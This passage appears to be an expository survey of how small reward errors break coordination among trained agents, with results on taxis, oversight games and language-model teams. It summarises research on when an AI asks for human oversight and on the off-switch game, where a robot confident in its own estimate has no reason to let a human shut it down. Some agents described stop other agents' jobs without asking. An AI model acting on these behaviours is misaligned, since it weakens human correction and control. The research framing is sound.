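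One reason is that players lose little by ignoring the equilibrium when the bonus is small. Suppose the other player claims 99, so the best response is 98. With a bonus and penalty of 2, claiming 98 earns 100 and claiming 100 earns 97. With a bonus and penalty of 50, the same two claims earn 148 and 49.

Level-k reasoning gives a similar answer. Let the level-0 player be equally likely to make any claim from 2 to 100, and let the bonus be $R$. Raising your claim from $a$ to $a+1$ then changes your expected payoff by

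$$\frac{100-2R-a}{99}.$$

A level-1 player's expected payoff rises with the claim until the claim reaches $100-2R$. With a bonus of 2, a level-1 player claims 96 or, equally well, 97, and each further level lowers the claim by only 1. Reaching the lowest claim, 2, would therefore take more than 90 levels. With a bonus of 50, a level-1 player already claims 2.

Real players don't all start from the same guess or stop reasoning at the same level. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022), a thesis with a chapter on this game co-written with David Freeman, varied the bonus and the range of claims to find out where players' reasoning begins. It found that players differ in how far they reason.

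*Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* (2008) changed each player's bonus separately. Raising the other player's bonus lowered a player's claims only if that player's own bonus was small. When both bonuses changed together, the player's own bonus accounted for the whole effect. The paper attributes much of the change in claims to risk aversion, which the simple level-k calculation leaves out.

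A theory in which people settle on an equilibrium and stay there predicts play poorly in both kinds of game. Under that theory, both players could keep choosing X despite the ten cents, and every claim in the traveler's dilemma would fall to the minimum even with a small bonus. A theory in which people reason a few steps from a rough guess is more accurate for both games. In the X–Y game, a single step can turn a match into a mismatch and cost each player the whole $5. In the traveler's dilemma, each step beyond the first lowers the claim by only a dollar, so people who stop after two or three steps are still close to the best outcome for the team.

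## AI agents trained on imperfect rewards

People who play these games usually stop reasoning after a few steps, but training can adjust AI agents thousands of times to fit whatever reward they receive. If that reward is slightly wrong, how much the team loses depends mainly on whether all the agents receive the same wrong reward and whether they change their behaviour at the same time.

### Training one policy or several

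In cooperative reinforcement learning, the common payoff is the reward engineers want the team to earn. The perturbation is the difference between that reward and the one in the training code. Engineers often train a model to predict the reward from examples, which keeps the average error small. But $\varepsilon$ is the largest error at any outcome, including outcomes the examples never covered.

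The agents often share one policy. Each collects its own experience, as Emmons and colleagues describe, and a pooled update then changes the policy for all of them. This is much safer than all the agents switching to their best responses at once, because a small pooled step follows the slope of the whole team's reward. If all the agents receive the same slightly wrong reward and training finds the shared policy that maximises it, the common payoff is at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best shared policy under the true reward. The proof is the same as for one agent updating alone.

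The taxis show what small steps do. Suppose each taxi gets a bonus of $\varepsilon$ for driving to work and drives there with probability $\tfrac12+x$. The slope of its payoff is $\varepsilon-2x$, so a training step of size $\alpha$ changes $x$ as follows:

$$x \;\to\; (1-2\alpha)\,x+\alpha\varepsilon.$$

For any step size between 0 and 1, $x$ settles at $\varepsilon/2$. With a bonus of 0.01, each taxi ends up driving to work 50.5 percent of the time, and the common payoff falls by 0.00005. With larger step sizes, each update overshoots by more than the last, until the taxis jump back and forth between the two groups.

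Deployment can remove this protection, because engineers often run a trained policy by always taking its most likely action. Run this way, a policy that sends each taxi to work 50.5 percent of the time would send both to work every time.

If the taxis have separate policies, small steps work even better. With a step size of 0.1, any difference between their probabilities grows by 20 percent per step, so a difference of 0.001 sends the taxis permanently to different groups after about 38 steps.

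| How the taxis respond to the bonus of 0.01 | Common payoff |
|---|---|
| One shared policy, small steps | 1.49995 |
| The same policy, always taking the likelier action | 1 |
| Separate policies, small steps, slightly different starts | 2 |
| Separate policies, both jumping to a best response | 1 |

So these taxis suffer the large loss only if their behavior changes abruptly. Agents that learn a value for each action and always take the one with the highest value, as in Q-learning, do behave this way, because a tiny change in the values can switch the action completely.

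Owners could cause the same problem later. Emmons and colleagues note that the users of a jointly optimised system might want to modify it, even to improve the common payoff. If every taxi owner retrains one taxi on the assumption that the others will keep their old policy, the owners are making a simultaneous best response.

### Errors in common and disagreements

When each agent has its own reward model, we can split its error into two parts:

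$$u'_i = u + e + d_i.$$

Here $e$ is the models' average error, and $d_i$ is the difference between the error of agent $i$'s model and that average. If the true payoff of an outcome is 2 and two models give 2.03 and 2.01, then $e$ is 0.02 and the disagreements $d_i$ are $+0.01$ and $-0.01$.

When all the agents in a team share a single reward model, they don't disagree about rewards, so the team can't lose more than twice the largest value of $e$ over a series of updates in which the agents take turns. Losses can add up in the fleet of slow taxis and in the traveler's dilemma because the agents there do disagree.

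Engineers can measure the disagreements without knowing the true payoff by running all the models on the same outcomes and comparing the results. They can't measure $e$ this way, because models trained on the same flawed examples may agree closely and all be wrong. Agreement also doesn't protect copies that jump to a best response, as in the taxi example.

### Tasks with many steps

Most trained agents face a series of decisions, which can be modelled as a Markov game. At each step, every agent acts and receives a reward, and they all move to a new state together. The agents maximise the expected sum of their rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

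Suppose each agent's reward is within $\kappa$ of a common reward at every step. The error in its long-run value is then at most

$$\kappa+\gamma\kappa+\gamma^2\kappa+\cdots=\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

For $\kappa=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible long-run value is 100, so a 1 percent error per step is still a 1 percent error in the total.

But the error can be large compared with the difference one decision makes to the long-run payoff. The earlier rule that small errors change nothing applies only when the payoff gap is above $2\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is now 1. A choice is therefore only certain to remain best if it is worth more than 2 above the alternatives in the long run, which is 200 times the error in a single reward.

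This worst case requires errors that consistently have the same sign. If the errors were independent at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.01, their discounted sum would have a standard deviation of only about 0.07. A learned reward model's errors are unlikely to be independent, because it makes the same error every time the agents return to the same state.

### A guarantee for a human and an AI

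*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies this bound to an AI agent and a human supervisor. At each step, the AI chooses to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can correct the AI's action only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

If the two have exactly the same reward, then a switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI can't harm the human. Overman and Bayati also prove an approximate version, for rewards that are each within $\kappa$ of a common one. Let $\Delta$ stand for the change in long-run value when the AI switches and the human's policy stays fixed. Then

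$$\Delta V_{\text{human}} \;\ge\; \Delta V_{\text{common}}-\frac{2\kappa}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \Delta V_{\text{AI}}-\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each of the two steps replaces one value function with another, once before the switch and once after, and each replacement adds an error of at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. So if the switch doesn't lower the AI's value, the human loses at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. For $\kappa=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$ this is 4, or 4 percent of the largest possible value if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the human's reward is the common reward, only one step is needed and the limit is 2, which is the usual $2\varepsilon$ bound with $\varepsilon=\kappa/(1-\gamma)=1$.

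The guarantee applies only if the switch doesn't lower the AI's own value. That value may fall if the human changes policy at the same time, even though the AI chose a best response to the human's old policy.

Overman and Bayati did train both players at once. In their first test, an AI had learned a route across a grid before three patches of lava appeared in its way. The players shared penalties of 50 for entering lava, 0.1 for asking and 0.1 for overseeing. Leaving out later steps, the shared payoffs when the AI is about to enter lava are as follows.

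| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **AI asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

This game has two strict equilibria. The good one has a payoff gap of 49.9, so no error below about 25 can stop it from being an equilibrium. The bad one, where the AI never asks and the human never oversees, has a gap of only 0.1, so a small error could even help the players leave it.

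At first, the AI asked and the human oversaw at about half of the steps. By the time they had learned to avoid the lava completely, each rate had fallen to 28 percent. Overman and Bayati then gave the players different rewards. Only the AI lost reward for asking, 0.05 each time, and only the human lost reward for overseeing, 0.5 each time. The players still never entered the lava, but the AI asked at about 40 percent of steps and the human oversaw at about 32 percent, so the AI asked without the human overseeing at at least 8 percent of steps.

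The large payoff gap explains this success better than the approximate guarantee, which is too weak to account for it. With private costs of up to 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, the human could lose 200, four times the penalty for entering lava, and the guarantee would still hold. The large gap also means that the experiment didn't test a team with tied actions.

A second test used two fine-tuned copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the AI and one as the human, on tasks involving tools such as email and smart locks. The copies had identical rewards and updated in parallel. After training, the AI asked in 99.4 percent of risky states and 3.9 percent of safe ones, while the human copy oversaw in 99.8 percent of risky states and 2.7 percent of safe ones. Simultaneous training can therefore work well when the best joint behaviour is deterministic and mistakes greatly reduce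 the reward.

### Robots that learn what a person wants

In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose payoff it doesn't know and has to learn. Emmons and colleagues count these as common-payoff games because the robot's payoff is defined to be the human's. Overman and Bayati trace the idea to two groups that introduced it independently, one led by Alan Fern in 2014 and the other by Dylan Hadfield-Menell in 2016.

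A robot that maximises the human's expected payoff, averaged over everything the human might want, has the same objective as the human but less information, so its uncertainty alone does not perturb the payoff. A perturbation appears when the robot replaces its uncertainty with a single estimate, or learns from the human's behaviour under a wrong assumption. Its payoff then differs from the human's by the error in the estimate.

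That replacement can also make errors harder to correct. In the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), the robot lets the human switch it off only if it is unsure of its own payoff and treats the human's decision as evidence. A robot that acts on one estimate as if it were certain has no such reason to defer, so the human may be unable to correct even an error that both could easily have found.

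The human and the robot in an assistance game may update in turns. A person can adapt to a household robot within minutes, while the manufacturer might retrain it once a month. Each retraining then lowers the human's payoff by at most $2\varepsilon$, but these losses can add up, even if only the robot's reward is wrong. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, the human's payoff might be exactly the lower claim, while the robot's also includes the bonus and penalty of 2. If both start at 100, the robot undercuts the human by claiming 99. The human then does equally well with any claim of 99 or more. If the human always matches the robot, the robot has a reason to undercut again and the claims fall to 2, but if the human stays at 100, the robot has no reason to go below 99.

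Robots that learned from the same person's data are likely to share errors in their estimates, so they may all choose the same chore when the person would want them to divide the work.

### Agents that represent different people

Many AI agents will work for different owners, whose interests may differ from the start. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each human, called a principal, hands all decisions to one agent. It separates control (how well each agent serves its own principal) from cooperation (how well the agents do together). Each has an alignment part, which compares preferences, and a capability part, which measures how well the agents achieve what they prefer.

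In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a road along the beach. A car gets 6 on the autobahn and 2 on the beach road, but if both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road. The autobahn is better whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. Even if each car does exactly what its passenger wants, the passengers are worse off on average than they could be.

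The loss can be far larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two agents with two actions each can be under perfect control and still have only one equilibrium, at which the principals lose almost everything there is to lose. Perfect control means that each agent has its principal's preferences and plays a best response. A prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs is an example:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
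|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Each agent always does better by defecting, so both defect and get 0.01 instead of the 0.99 they would get if both cooperated. The loss is 98 percent of the range between the lowest and highest payoffs, and other choices of payoffs can bring it as close to 100 percent as we like.

These payoffs are far from common, since a lone defector gets 1 and the other agent gets 0. But Sourbut and colleagues also prove a second lemma that is closer to payoff perturbation. It shows that in games with enough actions, the only equilibrium can be almost as bad as possible even when the agents' preferences are almost identical. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, the bonus of 2 becomes negligible as the highest claim rises, yet the fraction of the achievable payoff lost at equilibrium approaches 100 percent.

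A slight misalignment is enough to break the taxis' coordination. The alignment measure subtracts a constant from each payoff function, rescales it, and compares the results. It gives 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. In the version Sourbut and colleagues used in their experiments, a taxi with a bonus of 0.01 for one destination scores 0.995.

After both taxis switch to the same destination, the same framework gives each an individual capability of zero, because each is now taking its worse action. That seems harsh, since each chose the best response to the other's old strategy. The framework assesses only the agents' current behavior, so it would count the taxis' failure as incompetence when the cause was timing.

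Sourbut and colleagues also generated random games with about ten outcomes, varied one measure and held the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. The experiments covered only strategies without randomisation, so they left out cases like the coin toss.

### Experiments with noisy rewards and partners

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, added noise to the rewards of an agent learning a repeated stag hunt. In this game, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag. Hunting hare is safe, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone does badly. The stag hunt isn't a common-payoff game, because a lone stag hunter gets less than the partner who hunts hare.

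The agent trained for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a standard method that limits how much each update changes the agent's policy. Two other versions weakened or strengthened the updates after the agent chose stag, depending on how unpredictable the partner was. The score compares the pair's welfare with what it would be if the agent always played safe, so a score of 1 means no improvement over playing safe.

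| Learning method | No reward noise | Reward noise |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.51 | 2.49 |
| Weakened stag updates | 2.88 | 2.93 |
| Strengthened stag updates | 1.27 | 1.34 |

The reward noise had a standard deviation of 1 and made almost no difference. We can learn little about payoff perturbation from this, because noise that is different every time averages out over thousands of episodes, whereas a flawed reward model keeps adding the same bonus to the same action.

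Noise in the partner's behaviour also had little effect on PPO's score, which was 2.53 at a noise level of 0.5 and 2.51 at 1.0. According to the paper's abstract, ordinary learners lose cooperation irreversibly once a partner becomes noisy enough. But in a separate test with 40 percent partner noise, learners that ignored risk still chose stag more than 90 percent of the time, while those that avoided risk fell to about 50 percent. In the main experiment, the partner also played at random and never learned, so no two agents were updating at once.

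None of the studies cited here tests the worst case on trained agents. A direct test would train interchangeable agents until they reach a shared randomised strategy, then add the same small, fixed bonus to each agent's reward. It would compare the results when the agents update simultaneously and when they take turns. It could also vary the step size, which determines the outcome in the taxi example.

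### Teams of language models

Language-model agents usually get their objectives from written instructions, and their weights stay the same while they work. A perturbation would be a small difference between the agents' instructions or in how the agents interpret them. An update is a new decision that an agent makes after seeing what the others have done. Agents that work in parallel often make these decisions at the same time.

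*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes the closest parallel to the taxis. Sixteen agents with the same instructions each had one job to finish and chose between two servers. In one test, server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, and all the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round.

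In each of 12 groups of 16 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, every agent first chose A. A rejected ten agents' jobs, and those ten all switched to B, which had been idle. The eight who still had jobs to place after that all went back to A. The agents were repeating the taxis' cycle, each responding to the last round as if nobody else would. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the groups finished their jobs sooner.

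In another test, nine agents had one round left and saw a record of a successful job at A. The servers could have processed eight of the nine jobs. But when agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that A could recover from a failure, all nine chose A in each of 24 trials, so only six jobs got done each time. An agent that chose B while the other eight chose A would have been certain to succeed, compared with a two-in-three chance at A.

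Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's prompt, without explaining what it was for. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, giving the agents different numbers raised the average number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.25, and giving them all the same number lowered it to 5.12. The share of agents choosing each server was nearly the same in both cases, but the cases differed in whether the agents in a group made the same choice at the same time.

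The numbers had much the same effect as the taxis' tiny bonuses, which also hurt when they were shared and helped when they differed. But the numbers changed the agents' inputs, not their payoffs, and each agent was trying to finish its own job, not the group's. The experiment shows that copies of a model can crowd together in response to an irrelevant shared input, so it is plausible that they would also do so in response to a shared reward error.

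Other failures of language-model teams have different causes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers running the same model. In one task, both had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test patients, because catching 27 of the 28 cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

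Single agents and teams had the same two goals but balanced them differently. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with two of the four other models and 5 points or less with the other two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

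Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part of the program, and teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would miss patients, or fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The same behaviours accounted for less of the gap on the news task.

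The study didn't vary the agents' payoffs. The closest thing to a payoff difference came from dividing the work, since an agent told to finish one module has a narrower objective than the team. This difference in objectives isn't small, and it could hurt a team even if every reward were exactly right.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user, as in a delegation game. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent run a list of jobs, but their shared computing budget was too small to run every job. The paper compares these teams of agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible.

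| Model | One coordinator | Team with messaging | Team without messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The users wanted different things by design, so this isn't a test of small errors in a common payoff. Open conflict doesn't seem to explain the losses either. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank each other's jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, but runs in which this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

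Inaction was a more common problem. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Larger teams also used more of the budget on jobs they never finished.

In another setting, agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, each for one patient. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70.5 percent of patients, compared with 84.3 percent for a coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents more firmly to insist on a same-day visit and to act on what they heard from other callers. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3 percent, although every agent still worked for its own patient. The patients' different interests therefore can't have been the main obstacle in the clinic.

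## Ways to keep coordination intact under payoff error

Like the clinic, the taxis' coin toss needs a remedy that doesn't change the payoffs. Making the reward more accurate doesn't help, because any bonus above zero breaks the tie. Engineers have to change either the taxis' starting strategies or how the taxis update them.

### Assigned roles

A designer can write "Auto drives home, Mobile drives to work" into the software. The team then gets 2 instead of 1.5. Each taxi has a payoff gap of 1, so no error below 0.5 changes what either does.

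This protection holds only while the taxis are playing their roles. If a software reset sends both back to tossing coins, the next simultaneous update can still put them in the same place. Roles that come from real differences between the agents are safer. In another version of the game, Emmons and colleagues give Auto a permit only for the work entrance and Mobile a permit only for the home entrance. If $p$ and $q$ are again the taxis' probabilities of driving to work, the expected payoff is

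$$U(p,q)=1+p-q.$$

Auto gains 1 by driving to work and Mobile gains 1 by driving home, whatever the other does. With errors below 0.5, both can respond simultaneously from any starting point and reach the best outcome in one round.

Roles can also help the two robots that want one resource. If robot 1 is aggressive when its need is high and cautious otherwise, and robot 2 is always cautious, the team gets 5.25 on average, compared with 5.04 from the best shared strategy. Robot 1's choices beat the alternatives by only 0.5, though, so the guarantee covers errors below 0.25. Robot 2 also has to give way whenever robot 1 has high need, even if its own need is just as high.

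Interchangeable copies can't be assigned roles by name, but they can choose roles based on what they observe. Emmons and colleagues point out that agents sharing one policy can still behave differently, because each acts on its own situation. For example, the taxis could follow the rule that whichever is further north drives home. This rule can fail if the taxis are almost equally far north and their position readings are slightly off.

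### Taking turns, or updating at random

If the taxis take turns, each update lowers the shared payoff by at most $2\varepsilon$ and they end up at 2. But somebody has to decide the order, and the process is slow. Retraining one taxi per day in a fleet of 500 takes more than 16 months for a single round.

Private randomness can replace the fixed order. Suppose that in every round each taxi updates with probability one half, independently of the other. Starting from fair coins, with a tiny bonus for driving to work, one of three things happens in the first round:

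- With probability 1/4, neither updates and nothing changes.
- With probability 1/2, only one updates. It drives to work, and the other drives home as soon as it updates.
- With probability 1/4, both update and both drive to work. They then stay together until a round in which exactly one of them updates.

In the last two cases, the taxis have a one-in-two chance of splitting up in each later round, so they need two more rounds on average. The expected total is 10/3 rounds. After that, each taxi has a payoff gap of nearly 1 and stays where it is. The copies must draw different random numbers, because copies with the same random seed would always update together.

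Neither version protects against the slide in the traveler's dilemma, where each update is a small loss for the team, or against errors that change between moves.

### Pooling estimates and choosing centrally

A coordinator can collect every agent's estimate of the payoffs, average them, and assign each agent its part of the joint action with the highest average. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, neither is the average, so the team's payoff is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best available. The same argument applies to one agent updating alone, but there it only guarantees a payoff at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the agent's old strategy.

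Pooling payoffs doesn't prevent the one-step collapse if agents still choose separately. Suppose each taxi has a bonus of 0.01 for driving home. Averaging the two taxis' payoffs gives 1.01 if both drive home, 2.005 if they split up and 1 if both drive to work. A coordinator would split them up. But if each taxi uses these averages to choose its own best response to the other's old coin toss, it expects 1.5075 from driving home and 1.5025 from driving to work. Pooling has halved the advantage of driving home from 0.01 to 0.005, but any advantage is enough to make both taxis drive home, which lowers the common payoff to 1.

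Pooling alone works for the players in *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, who need to make the same choice. If they average their two readings before acting, they compare the same number with the same threshold and always match.

Having a coordinator choose the joint action requires communication and a lot of computation. Twenty taxis with two destinations each have 1,048,576 joint actions. A coordinator that searches only some of them, and finds one whose average estimated payoff is within $\gamma$ of the highest, can lose up to $2\varepsilon+\gamma$. A single broken sensor can also distort the average. If one of ten estimates is off by 20, the average moves by 2, enough to hide the whole benefit of splitting up. The median is safer because it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the true payoff as long as more than half of the estimates do.

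### A shared random signal

The taxis can watch one shared coin instead of each tossing their own. On heads, Auto drives home and Mobile drives to work, and on tails they swap. They always split up, and once they have seen the coin, each has a payoff gap of 1. If each taxi independently misreads the coin with probability $m$, the expected payoff is $2-2m(1-m)$, which is still about 1.98 when $m$ is 1 percent.

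For the taxis, a shared signal adds little to a fixed rule except that their owners share the two routes equally. A signal helps more when agents with slightly different readings of the payoffs have to agree on one of several nearly tied options, and it keeps the expected loss small in that case. In both cases, each agent must know which part is its own. Otherwise the signal only makes the copies move together, as the shared number did with Ezaki and colleagues' agents.

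### Small steps

The taxis can also keep updating at the same time but take small steps, as they did in training. To see why this works, give each a bonus of $\varepsilon$ for driving to work. Auto's payoff is then $U(p,q)+\varepsilon p$, which rises with $p$ at the rate $1+\varepsilon-2q$. Write $p=\tfrac12+x$ and $q=\tfrac12+y$. If both taxis follow their own slopes,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\varepsilon-2y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\varepsilon-2x.$$

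Adding and subtracting these equations separates what the taxis do together from what they do differently:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x+y)=2\varepsilon-2(x+y),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x-y)=2(x-y).$$

The sum settles at $\varepsilon$. The difference grows exponentially unless it is exactly zero. We can write the original payoff in the same terms:

$$U=\tfrac32-\tfrac12(x+y)^2+\tfrac12(x-y)^2.$$

Taxis that start with identical probabilities keep them identical, so each ends up driving to work with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/2$, and the team loses only $\varepsilon^2/2$. If they start with any difference, it grows until they split up for good and the payoff reaches 2. Unequal bonuses also split them up, even from identical starting points.

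Two gradient-trained networks with different random starting weights will normally find roles by themselves. A team that shares one policy keeps choosing roles at random with nearly equal probability, but its engineers can copy the policy, add a small random change to each copy and continue training the copies separately.

The guarantee also holds beyond the taxi example if the agents' errors are tilts or if all agents have the same error. In either case, the agents are all following slopes of a single function, the potential. Small simultaneous steps increase the potential, so the total loss stays within the same limits as when the agents take turns. The steps have to be small. For the two agents whose reward is the product of their numbers, a step size of 3 lowered the reward from −1 to −4, but a step size of 0.1 raises it to −0.81.

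Small steps don't help with every error. In the traveler's dilemma, each step shifts some probability from a claim of 100 to a claim of 99, so the players still begin to lower their claims, but more slowly.

### Noise in the learning process

Noise in real training supplies the small difference that separate taxis need. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) studies agents that score each action by keeping a running total of its payoffs, and choose high-scoring actions more often. In the best-known version, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Random shocks constantly disturb the scores.

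They prove that in any game, at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to playing a single action in finite time, and keeps returning to such play. If learning converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. Only strict equilibria are both stable and attracting.

The taxi game has exactly two pure-strategy equilibria, and the taxis split up in both. A small bonus for one destination doesn't change this, so the theorem also applies to the tilted game. Under learning, the coin toss can't last, and play can settle only on outcomes worth 2.

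The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will settle, or that the outcome will be good if it does. In the three-by-three game with equilibria worth 9 and 4, both equilibria survive the noise if they are strict. The paper's bound on the expected wait can also be extremely long, because it grows like $e^\lambda/\lambda$. In the version with $e^{\text{score}}$, $\lambda$ is proportional to the inverse square of the remaining uncertainty, which is 10,000 for a player with two actions to become 99 percent certain. The taxis would need far less time, since any difference between them grows exponentially once it appears.

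Where the noise enters also matters. Cauvin and colleagues note that in an older model, where players imitate one another, strong enough noise makes every combination of single actions stable, which would include both taxis driving home. Their own theorem about reaching near-certain play excludes noise that affects all players identically, so it does not cover copies that share one policy and one set of shocks. The drift away from mixed strategies seems hard to suppress. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) finds that it persists even in strongly monotone games, where learning without noise leads the players towards a single equilibrium, although that tendency partly counters the drift.

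### One policy, with a reward for randomness

Sharing one set of parameters makes small training steps safe but limits the taxis to 1.5. Engineers can make a shared strategy more robust with entropy regularisation, which rewards agents for randomising. It adds a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of each agent's strategy, and entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely.

With this bonus, a taxi's best response changes smoothly. If Mobile drives to work with probability $q$, Auto's best response is

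$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1+\varepsilon-2q)/\alpha}}.$$

Starting from fair coins, each taxi's probability of driving to work moves to about $\tfrac12+\varepsilon/(4\alpha)$. With $\alpha=1$ and a bonus of 0.01, this probability is 50.25 percent and the team loses about 0.00001, even though both taxis have switched fully to their new best responses. If $\alpha$ is above one half, repeated updates settle near the coin toss from any starting point, because a change in one taxi's probability causes a smaller change in the other's. If $\alpha$ is below one half, the taxis can again end up jumping back and forth together.

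In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove that such a threshold for entropy regularization exists in every finite cooperative task of the type they study, including tasks where agents see different things. Above the threshold, gradient training reaches the same policy from every starting point, and that policy treats interchangeable options alike. The proof covers idealised, continuous training with a separate parameter for each possible choice. They withdrew an extension to training with ordinary noisy steps after finding a mistake, though they still think it is true.

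They tested the idea in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can score up to 25 points. Agents play with the partners they trained with in self-play, and with agents from another training run in cross-play.

| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
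| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

A larger coefficient made independently trained agents almost fully compatible with each other but slightly reduced their self-play performance. After training, the agents always took their most likely action. This works in Hanabi, where a good shared strategy needs little randomness, but it would cause the collapse in the taxi example again.

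Too much randomness can also make coordination impossible. In one of the paper's games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for a reward of 10 if he is right or −10 if he is wrong. Alice can show Bob the pet, which reduces the reward, or end the game for a reward of 1. When showing the pet reduces the reward by 3, high entropy leads to the best symmetric policy, worth 7. When it reduces the reward by 8, showing the pet and guessing correctly would still earn 2, but Bob's guesses are so random that Alice ends the game instead. In Yokai, another card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents learned almost nothing.

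### Other-play and partners from other teams

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of cooperating with partners one has never met. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and if they pull the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for any of nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine, but an agent from another training run has probably settled on a different one. If both strangers choose among the nine at random, they average 0.11, so they do best by choosing the 0.9 lever.

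Other-play leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever by randomly relabelling interchangeable options for each agent during training. Agents then can't rely on an arbitrary agreement such as "pull lever 4", but they can still identify the 0.9 lever. This choice is also robust to payoff error, because its payoff gap is 0.9.

Adding other-play to a standard Hanabi method raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. When agents were also trained to predict whether their cards were playable, adding other-play raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

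Other-play doesn't help the taxis. Swapping the two destinations leaves their payoffs unchanged, so in training Auto is paired with a Mobile whose destinations are swapped half the time. Every strategy then yields 1.5, including "always drive home", and two taxis that learned this strategy separately would both follow it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a related failure in a two-round lever game. After a match in the first round, both players can repeat their choice or both can switch. The two plans score equally well under other-play, but a player who repeats won't match one who switches.

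Payoff errors can also hide the symmetries that other-play relies on. Suppose two firms estimate the levers' payoffs separately, with small errors. No two of the nine good levers then have exactly the same estimated payoff, so other-play finds no symmetry among them. Each firm trains its agent to pull the lever with the highest estimate, and the agents match about one time in nine. The firms could avoid this by treating levers as interchangeable whenever their estimates differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, which works here if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.025.

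In the closest test of such differences between firms, *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents for Yokai with 22 implementations, using eight random seeds for each. They kept the 11 whose agents played well with their own training partners. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, so the coding differences hardly mattered. The implementations varied the discount factor, among other things, which slightly changes what an agent maximises, but none put an error in the reward. The test also covered only one game and one training algorithm.

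Finding a task's symmetries is computationally hard. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by training a series of agents, each responding to the one below, and get competitive scores. Hu and colleagues had tried similar methods without success; Cui and colleagues instead trained all the levels at the same time. This method is risky for the taxis because, if the lowest level chooses by a fair coin flip, two level-1 taxis with the same bonus drive to the same place, and so do two level-2 taxis.

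Some tasks may need none of these methods. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that driving agents from five separate training runs did about as well with one another as with their own training partners.

### Training against the worst possible reward

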